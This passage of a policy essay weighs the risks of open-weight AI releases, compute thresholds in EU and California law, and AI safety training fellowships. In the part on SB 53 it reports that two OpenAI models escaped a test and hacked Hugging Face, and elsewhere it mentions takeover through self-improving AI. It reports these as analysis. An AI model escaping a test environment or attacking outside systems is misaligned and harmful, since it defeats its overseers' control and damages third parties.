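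Misuse and defence often involve the same skill. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, after a security fix was published but before it reached users. Zhipu reported that the model had also discovered 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, thought this was overstated, because a ransomware gang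 can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different victims. A tool that finds flaws probably helps people whose software updates itself every few weeks more than it helps a hospital with old machines.

Bostrom's favourable view of the short-run effects of openness predates models that can break into computers. His view still looks right for most uses, but harm from hacking or biological weapons could come quickly.

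Safety research by people outside AI companies is a more straightforward benefit. Researchers need a model's weights to study how it represents what it is doing, and most of them don't work at a company that has any. Their research is more relevant to the most advanced systems when open models are only a few months behind. However, a new release adds little to this research if a similar model is already available to study.

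The slower channels are harder to judge. A rival that downloads a strong model can build on it without repeating the work, so the leaders' advantage shrinks. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. Open models also compete on price. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Such prices give closed developers a strong reason to move faster to stay ahead, but they may also earn less and so have less money for training. It is therefore uncertain whether this channel raises or lowers risk, though people usually list it as a danger.

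Fear of concentrated power has been an argument for openness since at least 2016, when Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people didn't want a small group to create powerful AI and determine its values. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives smaller examples of the same concern: a broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them, and a Swiss public consortium has trained and released a national model. At the other extreme, Dean Ball of OpenAI warned of "full AI communism" if open models came to dominate, according to *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026).

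Open weights disperse power less than their supporters sometimes suggest. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer. A company with a stronger private model and a hundred times as many chips would still be much more powerful than the people who had downloaded K3. If self-improving AI made a lead of a few months decisive, an open model a few months behind would not prevent a takeover. An open model would be more useful against slower abuses, such as a government cutting its opponents off from AI.

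If the usual assumptions about each channel's direction are right, open release lowers risk through three channels (defence, research and dispersed power) and raises it through three others (misuse, diffusion to rivals and pressure to race). Because the channels split evenly, their directions alone don't show whether release raises or lowers risk overall. Predicting that requires estimating the size of each effect.

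### Marginal risk

A model that can help with something dangerous adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. The danger it adds is called its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for estimating marginal risk, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises that framework's six steps.

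The analyst first specifies the threat, which in the Firefox case could be a criminal with little skill and a few thousand dollars who attacks people still waiting for a fix. The second step is to ask how large that risk would be without open models, given that expert attackers didn't need AI. The third is to look at existing defences, such as automatic updates. The fourth is to gather evidence on how much risk the release adds, which requires comparing Lee's figure of $1,000 with what the same attack would cost with a hired expert or an older model. The fifth is to ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Mozilla could help here by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that the criminal could find victims.

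Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to review existing work on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other kinds of misuse. They found too little research to say how much risk open models added beyond that from older technology. They also attributed some of the disagreement in the field to researchers examining different steps of the framework with different assumptions. For example, one researcher could show that a model gave dangerous information and another could show that the information was already online, without contradicting each other.

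The US government came to a similar view that summer. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the Commerce Department's NTIA, advised the government not to restrict the open models then available. It recommended collecting and evaluating evidence of risks and acting on it, while keeping the option to restrict some models later. The report conceded that even with perfect forecasts of model performance, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

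NTIA's advice to wait before restricting open weights was reasonable in July 2024, when there was little evidence of serious harm and waiting carried little risk. Waiting is riskier when the next model might be the first dangerous one, because a restriction imposed after its release does nothing about the copies people already have. NTIA limited its advice to systems available at the time, so people can't fairly cite it in favour of releasing the much stronger models of 2026.

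Government institutes now test many open models, but the most important comparison, with existing tools and closed models, is still often missing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations don't make this comparison systematically. It adds that even a good comparison on the day of release doesn't settle how much harm will follow, because others can keep modifying the model. The White House's plan for voluntary vetting of advanced AI exempts open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The plan therefore leaves out the models that, unlike closed ones, nobody can withdraw after release.

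### What developers have measured before release

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in several years. Before the release, it tested how dangerous somebody else could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it web browsing and tasks related to creating threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, practice exercises in breaking into computer systems. They then compared the resulting models with closed models and other open ones.

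The modified gpt-oss remained weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below OpenAI's "High" capability level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. These results contributed to the decision to release the models.

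The design is better than testing an unmodified model, since attackers can modify what they download. OpenAI also has better training methods than nearly all attackers, which makes the estimate more cautious. However, the company had an interest in the outcome and defined the "High" level itself. The estimate also covers only what its researchers could do in 2025, while attackers can keep the weights and apply techniques invented later.

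A different approach is to prevent the model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text about potentially dangerous biology and one on unfiltered data. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after training failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

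This is promising because it leaves less for an attacker to recover. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remained.

Filtering seems less effective against hacking. When Moonshot prepared Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed cyberattack-related material from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

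| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Hacking depends on understanding software, and a company that sells a coding model can't remove that understanding. Zhipu had a similar experience with GLM-5.3. It rewarded the model for finding flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them improved more than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, up from 24.4 percent for its predecessor.

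The table shows that K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than K3, but on this test it gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from DeepSeek's open model. The unfiltered version would have beaten every other open model by almost five points. The filtering may therefore have kept the marginal risk close to zero, even though the model was still very good at hacking. However, this is a single test by the developer, and K3.1 Pro is better than its rivals at other things an attacker might need.

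### How far open models lag behind

The lag between open and closed models is the time defenders have to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on an index of many tests. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

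Open models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported for Epoch AI in October that GLM-5.3, the best open model at these tasks, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months for models released earlier in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

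These figures depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers train their models to do well on tests they can see. In contrast, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) cited a widely used index on which K3.1 Pro beat all but one closed model at its launch. Companies also have stronger models they haven't released, so the lag behind the best existing models is longer than any of these estimates.

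Some of the lag may depend on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Decoder reported that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. Distillation could explain why K3 nearly matched the leading closed models on general tests but did much worse in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments. The strongest closed models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned mostly from Claude's answers would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. If this explanation is right, a closed developer's safeguards can limit what its imitators learn, at least until they train the skill directly,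 as Zhipu did.

Distillation also affects whether the leaders can safely slow down. A three-month pause by the closed companies would let freely available models catch up if open developers make their own progress, but it would slow those developers too if they mostly copy. To make copying harder, Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit conversation histories in October and tightened the separation between its models, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Whether such measures make open models lag further behind, and by how much, will be good evidence of how much their developers depended on distillation.

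### Whether one more release changes anything

An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards will use the best open model. The marginal risk of a new release therefore depends heavily on which open models already exist. If a similar model is already out, the new one adds almost no harm or benefit. If a similar model would have come out two months later anyway, the release makes the harm and benefit start two months earlier.

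Those two months can matter a lot if defenders use them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months later, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has some of the same abilities. Zhipu had delayed the release by roughly two weeks for safety testing. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

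*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits warnings made in April about Mythos. Rob Wiblin had expected "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained it. In early October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, Lambert saw little public evidence of major change. He concluded that even an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, and would have looked more like an acceleration of existing trouble than a step change. A wave of critical vulnerabilities that people called "Black October" followed soon afterwards. By 30 October Lambert still largely stood by his view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

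Lambert's evidence is relevant to GLM-5.3 but less relevant to an open release of Mythos in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been repairing software for five months, and they wouldn't have had that time if Anthropic had published Mythos's weights. The wave of vulnerabilities is also hard to interpret, because a published vulnerability may mean that a defender found the flaw before criminals did, and people could have found many of these flaws with closed models. None of the incidents was the kind of catastrophe that "AI risk" refers to. Cyberattacks would have to become far more destructive, or lead to something worse, before GLM-5.3 noticeably affected the probability of such a catastrophe.

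### One release or a policy of openness

Whether a single release would raise or lower AI risk is usually easier to predict than whether a general policy of openness would. A model that recognises diseased cassava leaves has almost no way to contribute to a catastrophe, and one that matches an existing open model changes little. A model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, when no other open model could, would very probably raise AI risk. Releasing it would make serious misuse much easier, and most of the benefits don't depend on the dangerous ability, so the developer could get them by releasing a filtered version or waiting for better defences.

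One more model rarely changes who holds power or how fast companies race, so judgments about a release seldom depend on these slower effects. The DeepSeek models that shocked American companies in early 2025 were one exception. For most releases, the important effects are quick, and developers can test for some of them in advance.

A general policy acts through all six channels at once and for years. It covers models that can't be tested because they haven't been built yet. It also affects the lag, and therefore how long defenders have to prepare and how much of a lead careful developers can keep. A permanent ban on strong open models would reduce misuse but leave the most advanced AI with a few companies and governments, so people whose greatest fear is a human dictatorship may still oppose it.

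Adding up judgments about single releases doesn't solve this problem. If a government allowed any model that scored at most five percentage points above the best open model on Moonshot's hacking test, ten releases could raise the best open score from 33 to 83 percent. Each release would be correctly judged to add little, but it would also raise the baseline for the next one. Judging the policy therefore requires comparing the world after all ten releases with the world without any of them.

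A stricter rule would allow no model to exceed the best open one in a dangerous skill. Moonshot said it was trying to do something close to this. The rule would stop the baseline from rising as long as every developer followed it, but if one broke it, the limit would rise permanently for all the others.

No government can impose such a rule on all developers. According to Raschka, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December, almost three months further behind than the Chinese model K3.1 Pro. If Washington had banned American releases, attackers could still have downloaded K3.1 Pro. Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that these three companies and others had warned in an open letter that restrictions would drive users to Chinese systems. Several of the companies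 profit from open models, but the American lag supports their warning.

Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to keep releasing weights. Krywko reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing power. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. American chip controls may therefore have made open release more attractive, although Moonshot had published strong models before that shortage.

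Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) that most ideas for AI policy assume that a small number of companies control the strongest models and that governments can supervise those companies. Open models as strong as K3 undermine that assumption. He expected them to bring a boom in entrepreneurship as well as harms that nobody has thought of.

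## Compute thresholds in law

A law that regulates the strongest AI models has to define which models those are. Since 2023, lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a legal duty applies.

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but the law's effect on AI risk depends on what it requires or forbids for those models. The thresholds now in force mostly trigger duties to test models and report on them. Some proposals would instead require a licence for models above a threshold or ban them.

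### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, using the formula

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

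Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets one of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Training compute | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
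|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% | 6% |
| 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |

The smaller model would cross the EU threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Training compute grew about fourfold a year from 2010, and at that rate it takes only 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the difference between the two thresholds.

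The formula doesn't settle which parameters to count when a model uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10²⁵, about six times the threshold. The smaller figure is closer to the computation the chips performed. But Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, leaned towards counting all the parameters because the model's performance depends on all of them. Hooker also complained that no policy made clear which method to use.

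### The duties attached to each threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), developers had to tell the government about planned training, explain how they protected the weights, and share the results of tests in which people try to make a model do harm. Under the EU AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce any risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

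California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. According to the Carnegie Endowment, most of its duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on new models. They must also send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the provisions legislators gave up to satisfy opponents, including independent audits and a lower revenue threshold of $100 million. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)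 compares with California's.

### A first filter or a poor measure of risk

Heim and Koessler argued that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which models to examine more closely. A developer can easily calculate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Evading a threshold is also hard, because a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. A threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in chip rental and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

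Heim and Koessler did not think compute measures risk well. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean more risk, but each link is loose. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and each stage depended only on the one before, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. They therefore wanted a threshold to trigger, for the most part, only notification and testing, and the test results to determine which safeguards a developer needs.

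Hooker still thought thresholds were likely to fail. A threshold treats two models trained with the same compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. The best score by a small model on a public leaderboard had risen from 39 to 77 percent in two years. Biden's order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and one model had already used six times that much compute without being clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

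The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks because Hooker defined "small" by parameters, while the legal thresholds are set in operations. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as training one with 180 billion parameters on 0.67 trillion tokens. Some small models are good partly because their developers used a lot of compute to train them. The biological example is better evidence because it concerns what happened after a model crossed an actual threshold.

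Hooker proposed replacing the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable. However, it would select the same share of models in a year when all were harmless as in a year when half were dangerous. Developers also could not be sure in advance whether a new model would fall above it.

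### What has changed since 2024

Developers now get much of a model's performance from inference compute, the operations a model performs when somebody uses it. A model that works through a problem at length, or tries many answers and picks the best, can do more than its training compute would suggest. This is why Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores. A training threshold does not count inference compute, and the same model can become more dangerous when its user can afford more chips.

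Distillation and fine-tuning can also make a model more capable with little extra training compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, notes that a distilled model could fall below 10²⁵ FLOP while being nearly as capable as the model it learned from, and that the EU can classify a model by its abilities instead. SB 53 has no such alternative, though Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a yearly state review that can recommend new definitions.

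Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, has also become more important. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore the compute it uses, which was usually about 1 percent of the original training run and at most 14 percent in the language models they knew of. By 2026, reinforcement learning was such a large part of OpenAI's work that pausing it made news. California chose to count post-training compute, and that decision has held up better than Heim and Koessler's advice.

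Newer models can also be better without using more training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took 3.4 × 10²⁵. Both figures are rough, but they don't suggest that the improvement came from a larger training run. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would need less than the EU threshold in a little over three years.

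These changes weaken a threshold meant to reveal new dangers less than one meant to contain them. A distilled model needs a stronger teacher, so a new ability will usually appear first in a model well above the threshold. Regulators can learn about it from that model, even if smaller models match it a year later.

### How a reporting duty affects AI risk

A reporting duty can affect AI risk through at least five channels, and so far there is direct evidence of only one.

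| Channel | Effect on AI risk | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and outsiders learn more about strong models | Lowers | Observed |
| Developers near the threshold take more care | Lowers | Argued |
| Developers limit training compute to stay below it | Either | Argued |
| People wrongly assume that smaller models are safe | Raises | Argued |
| The costs of compliance favour large firms | Either | Argued |

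The first channel could also raise risk slightly, because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model sometimes take fewer precautions when they know one another's strength. But AI companies already advertise what their models can do, and California's quarterly reports on internal use go to the state, not to rivals.

The largest developers tested their models before any of these laws applied to them, though a developer that expects to cross a threshold may start testing earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a company's existing model documentation can satisfy the reporting duty if it contains the required information, so the duty may add little for many companies.

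If developers were avoiding the EU threshold, there would probably be many models just below it. Epoch AI's list has six models between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so at least some developers went just past it. This is weak evidence against avoidance, because most of the six predate the EU duties and the list leaves out models below the threshold. A stronger reason to doubt avoidance is that a company spending $70 million or more on a training run has little to gain by shrinking the run to avoid a report. Companies that did so might end up with weaker models, which would lower risk, or they might put the same effort into distillation and escape supervision.

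False reassurance is harder to rule out. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of risk even where no law requires it, and a judge could then underestimate the risk from a dangerous small model. Californian legislators at least knew about the problem, since the law's text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require new legislation.

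Compliance costs burden small firms more in Europe than in California, where firms with revenue under $500 million are exempt from most duties. The EU threshold will also cover smaller firms over time as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost under $2 million in 2028. If the duties drove small firms out, fewer companies would be able to build strong AI, which would make supervision easier but concentrate power.

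### What the laws had produced by late 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. The framework committed the company to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers. The company was confident that it had complied, and had assessed the models under a different framework. According to the Midas Project, that framework had no assessment for loss of control.

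Whoever is right, the dispute is an effect of the law, because outsiders could compare a company's conduct with a written commitment it had a legal duty to keep. The incentive to comply is weak, though, since the fine is at most $1 million per violation.

California's SB 53 was less useful when two OpenAI models escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and in August asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A lower compute threshold would not have helped, because OpenAI was already subject to SB 53, and the gap was in the law's definition of what a company must report.

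The EU legislator Brando Benifei complained that European officials learned of the same hack from a company blog post, according to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that these powers may also cover models that a company never releases.

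Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that on 24 August the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The requests show that enforcement has begun, but not yet that any developer has become more careful.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policies. That is sensible when the technology changes quickly, but evidence affects AI risk only indirectly. A company has to disclose something important, officials have to understand it, legislators have to act on it, and developers have to change what they do. Gathering evidence very probably lowers risk, but perhaps not by much, because the effect shrinks at each step.

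### Forecasts of how many models would qualify

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the range was 45 to 148 and the median was 81. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models above 10²⁵ and another 22 that might be. Only two, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, have estimates above 10²⁶. To reach the medians, the count above 10²⁵ has to grow by about 58 percent a year from mid-2025, and the count above 10²⁶ has to nearly triple every year. It is too early to know whether either count will grow that fast.

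Hooker wrote in 2024 that the EU Act would affect only a handful of models when it came into effect, but Epoch AI had counted 33 by the time the duties on developers began in August 2025.

People have also disagreed about how many models qualify today. Brookings wrote that no model met California's threshold and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well over that threshold, and considers this one of its more precise estimates. Only nine of the 33 models on its list have estimates of that quality. For many of the others, it inferred compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch AI tried the method on Qwen-2.5 72B, whose training compute is known to be 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it got 1.5 × 10²⁵, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Developers can easily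 measure their own training compute, but it is much harder for anyone else to do so, so a duty to notify the government is useful in itself.

More models also mean more work for regulators. The EU unit that evaluates them had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each model on Epoch AI's list. If the median forecast is right and the unit doesn't grow, there will be between four and five models per person by the end of 2028.

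Nobody seems to have predicted how briefly the American threshold would last. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, a month before the release of Grok-3, the first model on Epoch AI's list to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers may have reported planned training to the government while the order was in force, but it ended before it could apply to more than perhaps one or two finished models. Forecasting the order's effect on AI risk would have required predicting the result of the presidential election.

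### When the threshold triggers a licence or a ban

The direction of a reporting duty's effect is fairly clear because the duty is easy to meet. It probably lowers AI risk a little, since the information has some value and few developers would change their plans to avoid reporting. The benefit will likely shrink as more of models' ability comes from inference and distillation, unless lawmakers update the thresholds or add tests of what models can do.

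A stricter duty could lower risk much more, because a regulator could stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. But it would also make the sign of the net effect less certain, because avoidance grows faster than the other channels. Developers have little reason to avoid the duty while it is less of a burden than training a smaller model, but avoidance becomes worthwhile once the duty is the greater burden.

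Under a ban on training above 10²⁵ FLOP, developers would have a strong incentive to improve models in ways that don't count toward the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could then perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If developers published their methods, people no government supervises could use them too.

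Because compute is only weakly linked to risk, a threshold also does more harm when the duty it triggers is strict. Suppose that 100 models exceed a threshold and five are dangerous. A duty to test all of them makes the developers of the 95 harmless ones spend some time and money. A ban also stops those 95, including any that would have helped with safety research or defence, and does nothing about a dangerous model below the threshold.

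*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes making limits on training much harder to evade by building the limits into chips, licensing the chips' use, and tracking who owns them. If this worked everywhere, it would amount to an enforced global slowdown, the kind whose effect on risk is easiest to predict. If only some countries took part, it would slow their developers while others continued. Licensing would also let officials choose who may build the strongest AI, which matters to anyone worried about concentrated power. Heim and Koessler accepted that a compute threshold could trigger some precautions before a model is tested, provided regulators could lift them if the model turned out not to need them.

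## Programmes that train and place AI safety researchers

Laws that make developers test and report on their models only help if somebody can interpret the results. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, estimates that roughly two to three thousand people worldwide work full time on trying to make AI go well. Talent programmes try to raise that number by teaching newcomers, paying them while they learn and helping them find jobs.

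These programmes immediately increase the number of people with the skills to work on AI risk. Those people then choose how to use their skills. People with the same concerns founded some of the companies now competing to build AI.

### Fellowships, courses and placements

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers. In its ten-week autumn 2026 round, MATS offered each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, free housing and meals, and a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI or from an independent group. A round has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*. The mentors are volunteers and choose their own fellows.

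BlueDot Impact reaches far more people and requires less of them. It runs free courses in which groups of professionals study AI safety, AI governance or biosecurity. It started in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge, had 400 participants in its first AI safety course a year later, and has now taught more than 10,000 people. It has also awarded $12.6 million in grants to people who want to change careers or start a project.

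The Horizon Fellowship pays people with technical expertise to work for a year or two in a US federal agency, a congressional office or a Washington think tank. The Federation of American Scientists does similar work, and its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces fellows whose projects include improving how the government evaluates the strongest models.

AI companies also run programmes. In autumn 2026 Anthropic invited professors, founders and senior engineers from other fields to spend up to six months on safety research as residents, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It hoped every resident could go on to full-time AI research, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

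### Where the alumni went

The published placement rates are high. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds, and 78 percent of those who replied were doing alignment research. In 2026 MATS reported that 80 percent of its pre-2025 alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. Chris Clay looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and got a similar preliminary result.

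| Source | People covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 respondents | 78% in alignment research, 1.4% in capabilities |
| MATS announcement, 2026 | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | 80% in AI safety or security, 10% cofounded a safety start-up |
| Clay | More than 600 alumni of nine fellowships | About 80% still in AI safety |

The 1.4 percent figure for capabilities (work to make AI more powerful) represents one person. Only 46 percent of alumni answered the survey, and about 85 did not. The true share working on alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of those 85 did, to 90 percent, if all of them did. Clay's result makes the low end unlikely, because he did not rely on survey responses.

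Few alumni seem to have openly switched to capabilities work, but alignment and capabilities work overlap a good deal. For example, someone who trains Anthropic's models to follow instructions counts as an alignment researcher, and that work also makes the models more useful to customers.

BlueDot's main figure is harder to interpret. The organisation has said that 25 percent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but has not defined the term. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500, about as many as work full time in the whole AI safety field. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity and may not count everyone who takes a course as a graduate, but even so, "impactful roles" probably includes many jobs outside AI safety.

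A placement rate would mean very little for Horizon, because the fellowship places its fellows. A better measure would be what fellows do after the fellowship, or what their offices do differently because of them.

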